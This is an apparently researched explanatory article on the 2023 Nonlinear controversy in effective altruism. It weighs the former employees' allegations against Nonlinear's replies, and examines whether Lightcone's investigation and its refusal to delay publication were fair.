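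Brennan worked out a timeline from the messages. The Spartz brothers declined to get Alice a burger from a particular restaurant because they wanted to work somewhere with a nicer atmosphere. Woods, who was also ill, went to a shop and bought her mashed potatoes. The brothers ordered a vegan burger the next evening, but Alice denies receiving it. Apart from the potatoes and a light breakfast, she seems to have eaten nothing between dinner on one day and dinner two days later. So she did barely eat, but it is untrue that nobody would go out to get her food. Brennan could not tell why Alice had not eaten the food in the house.

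The allegation about drugs is more serious. Pace wrote that Woods asked Alice to bring "a variety of illegal drugs" across a border, some recreational and some for productivity, and that the founders dismissed her worry that this was dangerous. Nonlinear says the story is false and that Woods asked for antibiotics and one pack of ADHD medicine from a pharmacy, in a country where she had previously seen such medicines sold without a prescription. When Alice found that she needed a prescription, Woods and Drew Spartz told her not to worry about it, though Nonlinear says she got one anyway. Nonlinear also says Pace knew the request was for legal medicine.

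In Pace's paraphrase of the September call, though, the founders say they asked for "some productivity-related and recreational drugs" and did not push hard. Either Pace misreported them and Spartz did not correct the error when he praised the summary, or the December reply leaves out part of the request. The screenshots support Nonlinear's account of the medicines, but they cannot show whether anyone asked for something else in conversation.

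Brennan disputed the description "legal medicine", identifying the drugs as Ritalin and Adderall and arguing that carrying amphetamines into the United States without a prescription is a felony, even if the buyer did not need one abroad. Brennan thought Woods probably had not known this, because she published the messages in her own defence. Chloe also alleged that Woods had told her to buy cannabis in countries where it was illegal and, when she refused, offered to teach her how. Brennan found no denial of this in Nonlinear's reply.

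Nonlinear does not deny that Chloe drove without a licence in Puerto Rico for one to two months. Pace reported that Chloe could not drive and learned only after starting the job that it involved driving. Drew Spartz gave her lessons, but she then found that she could not get a licence in Puerto Rico. She says the founders strongly encouraged her to drive anyway. She stopped after a minor collision with a street post.

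Nonlinear says that she was keen to drive, often drove for fun and could always have taken an Uber at its expense. It also says that she stopped for about a week, then started again without any pressure. Pace had warned of a substantial risk of jail, but the penalty was a $50 fine. His other worry, that an inexperienced driver might hurt herself or someone else, doesn't depend on the size of the fine.

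Chloe agreed that she had been excited to learn. She said driving would let her do her job, get away from the group, and go places without having to persuade someone to take her each time. Brennan accepted that Woods may not have meant to pressure Chloe, but thought Chloe had no realistic alternative to driving, because Ubers were unreliable there and shopping was part of her job. That seems right, and the mistake was to fill a job that required driving with someone who could not drive.

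### Woods's messages to Alice

Pace published messages that Woods had sent Alice after she quit. He read one as a veiled threat to destroy Alice's career if she shared negative information. He also objected that Woods had offered Alice basic help when she was in serious need, on condition that Alice not say bad things about Woods. In Pace's paraphrase, the founders describe this as an offer of rooms with their friends if Alice promised not to lie to those friends.

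Nonlinear's paraphrase of the warning was that Alice should stop attacking Woods, who had not yet shared the truth about what Alice had done, and that sharing it would end Alice's career. Nonlinear argues that it is fair to warn a slanderer before correcting the record, and that people call a junior person brave for telling their side but accuse a senior person of retaliation for doing the same. It says that Alice and Chloe had criticised it around the community for a year and a half without any retaliation.

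Nonlinear is entitled to correct falsehoods, and some people were clearly wrong about what it had paid Alice. But Woods had told Pace in March 2023 that she expected an understanding with her employees that neither side would speak badly of the other, which would cover true complaints as well as false ones. Pace also reports that Woods said in the same conversation that she gave Alice negative references and advised people not to hire or fund her. If that is accurate, Woods had already begun telling her side where it could affect Alice's career. Even going by Nonlinear's wording, a former worker with little money would have good reason to keep quiet.

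### What the workers said for themselves

One of the two, whom Pace did not identify further, contributed a short statement to his post. She wrote that she had been reluctant and frightened to take part, that she felt no malice, and that she wanted a friend considering a job at Nonlinear to have this information when deciding.

In a long comment that September, Chloe wrote that the contract and salary were not really the main problem. She described a job in which the founders set up needlessly difficult situations and told her she could have anything if she negotiated cleverly enough, which made failure seem like her own fault. To get a lift to a city half an hour away, she wrote, she looked up tourist attractions there and pointed out that a shop sold Spartz's favourite cereal. She said that each person's time had an hourly value, with Spartz's the highest and hers the lowest. By her account,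 even her pay was unclear, and Spartz told her only after buying her a laptop that it counted towards her January salary.

The two sides' accounts of one of Chloe's days off illustrate the dispute. Chloe says she told Spartz she needed the day to herself, and he replied that organising things was fun for her. She says she arranged a ferry trip for seven people in under an hour, checking passports and entry rules, and then called about ten rental businesses while the others sat in a café. Nonlinear describes the same day as an hour's work on a weekend in return for a free trip to a Caribbean island, and says it never happened again. Chloe had warned that her stories were hard to document, and the contract and recordings do little to confirm or refute them.

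Neither worker seems to have publicly answered Nonlinear's December reply. Brennan, writing after it appeared, knew of no public statement by Alice, and Chloe's only one seems to be the September comment posted from her forum account.

Nonlinear attributed both workers' complaints to long-standing mental-health problems. Brennan objected that people with such problems can still suffer mistreatment and describe it accurately, and may be easier to exploit. Brennan also thought disclosing private medical history was an unacceptable response to criticism.

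### What Nonlinear conceded and changed

Nonlinear admitted that Spartz had snapped at Chloe on a stressful travel day and should have apologised at once. It also admitted that Woods had gone three weeks without properly discussing work with Alice, which let their misunderstanding continue. Nonlinear otherwise called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated, and said it could not improve in response to those.

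Nonlinear also argued that two unhappy people out of 21 was no worse than one would expect anywhere. Pace had counted about seven workers, and Brennan found at least twelve to fourteen, depending on who counts as an employee. The total matters less than Nonlinear suggests, because most of the others worked remotely. By Pace's count, Alice and Chloe were the only employees who lived with the founders, and both left unhappy.

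All of Nonlinear's employees now work remotely and live apart from the founders. Nonlinear no longer pays people mainly by covering their living costs, and it hires assistants only if they have done the job before and know they like it. At least one of these changes came before the public dispute, since Woods told Pace in March 2023 that she would not live with employees again.

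## Was the investigation fair, and how did the community respond?

Complaints about Nonlinear circulated privately for more than a year before Pace published them. According to *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), Alice and Chloe began describing their time there to people in EA in mid-2022. They also told the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. They asked CEA not to tell Nonlinear, so Nonlinear could hardly answer their complaints. CEA discussed a public post with them, but they were unwilling to write one. In November 2022 someone posted vague, anonymous allegations on the EA Forum. CEA did not invite Nonlinear to present at conferences, and a former intern turned down work on Superlinear because of the rumours.

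In March 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace that Pace managed. Woods's references were good, but someone else strongly advised against inviting the pair. Pace let them come and told Woods that the complaint troubled him. During the visit a second person warned him about them. He drafted a paragraph for the offices' chat channel, saying that former employees felt Nonlinear had taken advantage of them and that something seriously bad had probably happened. The second person asked him not to post it, for fear of reprisals against the workers.

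Pace later wrote of the investigation, "I worked on it because I thought it would be easy." The workers wanted accusations that people would take seriously, because they expected readers to dismiss a weak post and Nonlinear to then retaliate quietly, perhaps by contacting their employers. Pace decided he had to learn enough to vouch for the accusations, although he had little experience of such work. He finished a first draft on 15 June, got written consent from both workers on 30 August, and published about a week later.

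The figures for how long the investigation took cover different things. In the September post, Pace gave 100–200 hours for his investigation, including more than 30 hours of calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders. A week later he counted about 320 hours over six months, covering all the work it took for him to feel confident of the basic picture and for the workers to feel comfortable with publication. Habryka's figure of nearly 1,000 hours covers the whole Lightcone staff. The founders got a three-hour call, in addition to the half-hour or so that Woods had spent discussing the complaints with Pace in March.

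### The last week before publication

Pace told Nonlinear about the planned post only on the Friday before it appeared, as he confirmed in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*. The three-hour call took place about 60 hours before publication. Lightcone had sent the founders a summary of about 2,000 words, which Habryka says covered all the important claims. Woods says the founders learned of many accusations only from the full draft, which reached them less than a day before publication, while they were travelling.

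The founders asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace refused to wait, although he had told them by email that he now found Alice's reports less reliable and expected the founders to be able to prove a number of their points.

Spencer Greenberg, who was on friendly terms with everyone involved and sometimes advised Nonlinear without pay, saw a nearly final draft on the Wednesday and warned Pace that it contained serious errors. Pace changed a passage that quoted employee reviews of Emerson Spartz's old company from after Spartz had left. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent screenshots about the vegan food. Habryka says Pace did not get around to adding them before the post went live.

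Spartz wrote to Lightcone that if it published the draft as it was, Nonlinear would sue it and Pace personally for libel, "for the maximum damages permitted by law". Woods later said the threat was about publishing before anyone had looked at Nonlinear's evidence. A commenter read the email as also threatening a suit if Pace took the extra week and then left the post unchanged. Lightcone published on schedule on 7 September 2023. Nonlinear does not seem to have sued.

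Pace then paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, as he had announced in the post. Most mainstream American newspapers ban paying sources because money can influence what people say. How much that matters depends on whether the two expected to be paid when they talked to him.

### Why Lightcone would not wait

Habryka made most of the public case for refusing to delay publication by a week. He argued that a source is most vulnerable while the person she fears has the draft and nobody else does. Once the post is public, he said, she can send a link to an employer or friend who comes under pressure, and they will understand the situation. The workers also wanted a publication date they could rely on. Another week would have extended the time between notice and publication from six days to thirteen.

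Habryka also expected one delay to lead to another, because Nonlinear could keep producing plausible evidence that would take a long time to check. He thought the sources might suffer for having talked, and that Lightcone would lose about 40 hours of work if it waited a week, because its staff would find it hard to concentrate on anything else. He argued that requests for a little more care, though each sounds reasonable, together stop almost everyone from reporting bad behaviour.

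Habryka's main example was FTX. He had kept his concerns about the company largely to himself, which he considers one of the worst mistakes of his career. He remembered hearing about people who had planned to warn others about its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, but came away disarmed after talking to him, without getting a real answer. Pace made a similar comparison, pointing out that Bankman-Fried too was a fairly minor figure when people first heard serious accusations about him. Pace wanted to catch bad actors before they became powerful.

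Pace had also warned readers that he had searched for negative information, so that they could allow for it. He said afterwards that he had wanted people to be able to discuss the accusations openly, not to punish Nonlinear, and he felt he had achieved his aim when Chloe posted her own account. He could forgive many of Nonlinear's experiments, including the travelling household, but not intimidating people into silence.

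The danger to the sources is the best of these arguments. The FTX comparison supports publishing but does little to justify doing so on that Thursday. Greenberg suggested giving Nonlinear one week, removing anything it could disprove, and then publishing regardless. A fixed deadline would have dealt with the worry about endless delay. His own psychology replication project gives the original researchers at least a week to point out errors, and it always releases the results. Habryka replied that the summary and the call had already served that purpose, but Nonlinear had not yet seen the full draft.

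### The case against Pace's method

Nonlinear says it told Pace that it had proof of Chloe's written contract and that he refused to look at it. Spartz compared the post to a trial in which the jury hears only the prosecution, and pointed out that people rarely change their minds later. Habryka answered that trials are public too, and that Nonlinear was now free to present its evidence. But Pace had already told readers what to think, predicting that if Nonlinear hired more people in EA, it would more likely than not "chew up and spit out" other idealistic young people.

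TracingWoodgrains, a law student and podcast producer who had never heard of Nonlinear before December 2023, wrote the fullest criticism. He opens *Effective Aspersions* by imagining *The New York Times* investigating effective altruists the way Pace investigated Nonlinear. He argues that they would be furious, yet they praised Pace's post as careful work. In his view, readers took Pace's warning about negative information as a sign of honesty, but would have taken the same warning from a newspaper as an admission of bias.

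The essay mainly argues that Lightcone avoided key witnesses until the last week. By its count, only five people were present for most of the events that alarmed readers, and Lightcone avoided three of them. Hundreds of hours with other people could do little to make up for that. Five is a little too low, since the house often had guests, but few guests would have known what the founders had promised about pay or said in private. TracingWoodgrains considers the number of hours irrelevant because "The test is accuracy." A writer who is likely to receive important contrary evidence soon is not ready to publish.

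TracingWoodgrains also defended the threat to sue. Under the usual American rule, a person who repeats a defamatory claim is as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name their source and say they do not believe it. An opinion can also be defamatory if it implies false facts. So writing "Alice reported" would not by itself have protected Pace. A plaintiff would still have to show that the claims were false and that Pace was at least careless, and TracingWoodgrains did not say that Nonlinear would have won. He used the law as a guide to what writers owe the people they accuse. In his view, people can legitimately threaten to prove their case in court when someone is about to damage their reputation and won't look at their evidence.

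Jeff Kaufman, who had earlier urged people to show organisations criticism before publishing it, took a position in between. He did not want libel threats to become common, since abuse is often hard to prove even when it happened. But Nonlinear had first asked for time and threatened to sue only after Lightcone refused, and Kaufman did not think the threat was wrong. Habryka considered it intimidation, and said a libel suit would be worse than someone calling his family, especially for a person who could not afford a lawyer. But the email containing the threat named Pace and Lightcone, not the workers, and Habryka thought Lightcone, with a budget of $3–4 million a year, could pay for a defence.

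TracingWoodgrains wanted the community to declare a mistrial, with Lightcone retracting the post and apologising. He thought the process had been so unfair that any mistakes Nonlinear had made with its workers no longer mattered for the community's purposes. Kaufman thought a mistrial would do harm, and that people should do their best with the evidence they had. Kaufman was right. A court can retry a case after a mistrial, but nobody was offering to investigate Nonlinear again, so a retraction would have withdrawn the workers' complaints along with Pace's errors.

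### Three journalists' answers

Habryka said that these standards would have made the post impossible to publish, and told TracingWoodgrains to ask any experienced investigative reporter. They agreed on a hypothetical case and recorded their opposing predictions beforehand. In the case, reporters have spent six months on an exposé, and their anonymous sources fear retribution and want a fixed publication date. The group under investigation learns of the article seven days before publication, asks for another week to rebut it, and eventually threatens to sue. Two hours before publication, a contact sends evidence that casts doubt on one statement but does not definitively disprove it, and the reporters must decide whether to publish or wait.

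Katie Herzog, who co-hosts the podcast *Blocked and Reported*, would have waited to publish, and said that accuracy comes first with or without a legal threat. Her co-host, Jesse Singal, said it depended on whether the group could show that the claims were wrong. He would press the group for specifics, which he thought it should be able to produce fairly quickly, but would not let it delay the article indefinitely. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* would have been very wary of promising sources a publication date, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done". She called the request for more time a judgement call, but would not publish a story she was unhappy with just to meet a deadline.

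TracingWoodgrains later told Habryka that all three had disagreed with Lightcone's decision. Herzog clearly did and Lewis probably did, but Singal's answer was conditional. Herzog and Singal were also TracingWoodgrains's bosses, though he had not told them which case he had in mind. The hypothetical was fairly favorable to Lightcone, though, since it used wording Habryka had accepted and gave the accused slightly more notice than Nonlinear had received. Lewis identified the underlying mistake, promising a date before hearing from the other side.

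### Habryka's objections and Pace's missing reply

Habryka called *Effective Aspersions* premature. He said most of the "falsehoods" it listed were true as far as he knew, and that readers should wait a week or two for a response Pace was working on. He also complained that he and Pace had not seen the essay in advance, and said he could have disproved at least one or two of its claims. Several people noticed that this closely resembled what Nonlinear had asked of him in September. Habryka admitted that it looked contradictory and offered to explain after Pace had responded. TracingWoodgrains said he had shown Habryka the section with new information, and that the rest came mostly from their public exchanges.

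Habryka had a point about the list, which includes Alice's complaint about waiting for her salary even though Brennan found two late payments in Nonlinear's own screenshots. But according to TracingWoodgrains, Habryka agreed that the claim about vegan food was substantially wrong as Pace had written it.

Pace said in December that he would compare Nonlinear's reply with his post and acknowledge any errors. He then narrowed this to the two or three claims that most contradicted him, and said he would publish what he found. He does not appear to have done so. That promise is still the newest entry in the EA Forum's list of his comments, and TracingWoodgrains, reviewing his own essay almost a year and a half later, wrote that no reply had ever come. Pace was not obliged to keep investigating, and had said in September that he was finished. But Lightcone had asked readers to suspend judgement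 until he answered, and had justified publishing early partly by saying that Nonlinear could correct the record afterwards.

### What CEA's Community Health team said

Pace also criticised CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people and groups in the movement. He called it an "institutionalized whisper network" that collects sensitive information and seldom acts on it through any process that outsiders can inspect. Four of his interviewees would talk only if he promised not to share what they said with the team. He thought disbanding the team might be better than letting people believe it would protect them.

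Chana, a manager on the team, agreed that it was not "the EA police" and said that it did not see pursuing justice as its mission. It hears concerns, tries to solve problems and advises other organisations. It often cannot explain what it has done, because people ask it to keep even its own actions confidential. It may also decline to act if a complainant won't let it ask for the other person's side. Chana rejected Pace's suggestion that the team rarely used what it knew, and said that it seldom published findings partly because doing so takes so much time. Pace's own investigation took 320 hours, which supports her point about time. A commenter found that the team had handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in a year around 2021. At 320 hours each, investigating those cases would have occupied about three people full-time.

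Pace replied that a system is not very just if people often don't know what they are accused of or why they are being punished. If TracingWoodgrains's account is right, CEA had treated Nonlinear this way by withholding invitations over complaints it could not discuss. TracingWoodgrains also criticised the team for supporting Pace's post in September. A member told him that the team tends to send messages of support to people who are going through something hard or trying to protect others, without necessarily endorsing their methods.

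### How opinion moved

In September most readers sided with Pace. Habryka's defence of publishing on time was far more popular than Greenberg's warning, although people heard Greenberg out politely. Geoffrey Miller, who wanted Pace to meet the standards of professional journalism, had a more mixed reception. In a Forum poll, the most common answer was support for the decision not to delay. The legal threat badly hurt Nonlinear's standing with readers, and one commenter said it had reduced their sympathy by about 98%.

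Nonlinear probably also lost support because of its long silence. In September, one reader promised to publicise any strong evidence against Pace's account, but scaled back the promise after hearing that the reply might run to hundreds of pages. After the reply and *Effective Aspersions* appeared in December, many readers became more critical of Pace's method. One changed an upvote on his post to a downvote. Another, who had thought his refusal to wait was a simple mistake, now considered it "egregiously bad".

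Opinion of Nonlinear moved less. One reader who had defended Nonlinear after the December reply became more cautious again after reading Brennan, but still did not think the evidence showed that it did more harm than good. Brennan's review, which mainly criticized Nonlinear, received 314 points on the EA Forum. Kaufman thought that Nonlinear had clearly treated both workers badly. He was glad that Lightcone had collected the information, but thought that its rushed fact-checking might have made the whole effort more harmful than helpful. He wrote that the two sides' conflicting screenshots and stories seemed to have left most of the community unsure what to think. He argued that Lightcone's post would have been much more effective if it had led with airtight accusations and put the less certain ones in supplementary material.

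### What to do next time

Much of the disagreement is about how sure someone should be before making an accusation public. Pace said he would rather report that he gave a terrible accusation a 25% chance of being true than wait until he was 90% sure. That can protect people who would otherwise get no warning. But if his probabilities are right, three out of four accusations he reports at 25% are false, and readers tend to remember the accusation better than the probability. TracingWoodgrains would accept fewer warnings if they were more accurate.

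Kaufman proposed rules that would work under either view. People describing their own mistreatment need not show a draft to whoever hurt them, but someone repeating another person's accusations should show the accused each factual claim. The writer should set a deadline at the start and extend it only after adding new claims. If time is short, the writer can ask the accused to disprove the few claims they consider most clearly wrong, and be more sceptical of their other objections if no proof arrives. Another commenter warned that checking can increase the writer's legal risk, because a libel suit becomes more dangerous if the accused pressures a source into retracting before publication.

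Brennan was more interested in preventing such disputes. He or she argued that employers should pay people in money, that nobody should be their employee's friend, housemate, mentor and cleaning client all at once, and that charities should keep proper accounts and file the required paperwork. One commenter on Pace's post complained that the community encourages experiments with few boundaries and then blames the people involved when one fails. Brennan's rules would probably have done more good than better journalism, since an ordinary salary and separate homes would have removed most of what the two sides were arguing about.

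### Nonlinear's standing

Pace recommended excluding Nonlinear from any professional community that wants people to be free to describe bad experiences at work. Others wanted milder measures. Brennan opposed expelling the founders from EA, but also opposed letting them promote themselves at its conferences or on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Habryka thought that Nonlinear should not get tables at the conferences or money from the main EA funders, and that people should warn young effective altruists about it. He did not want the founders harmed and was fine with them continuing to work among themselves.

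No EA organisation seems to have announced a formal decision. Woods turned to audiences outside the movement. In his later review, TracingWoodgrains said he had learned nothing that changed his assessment. He was impressed by effective altruists' response to his criticism but unimpressed by the rationalists'.
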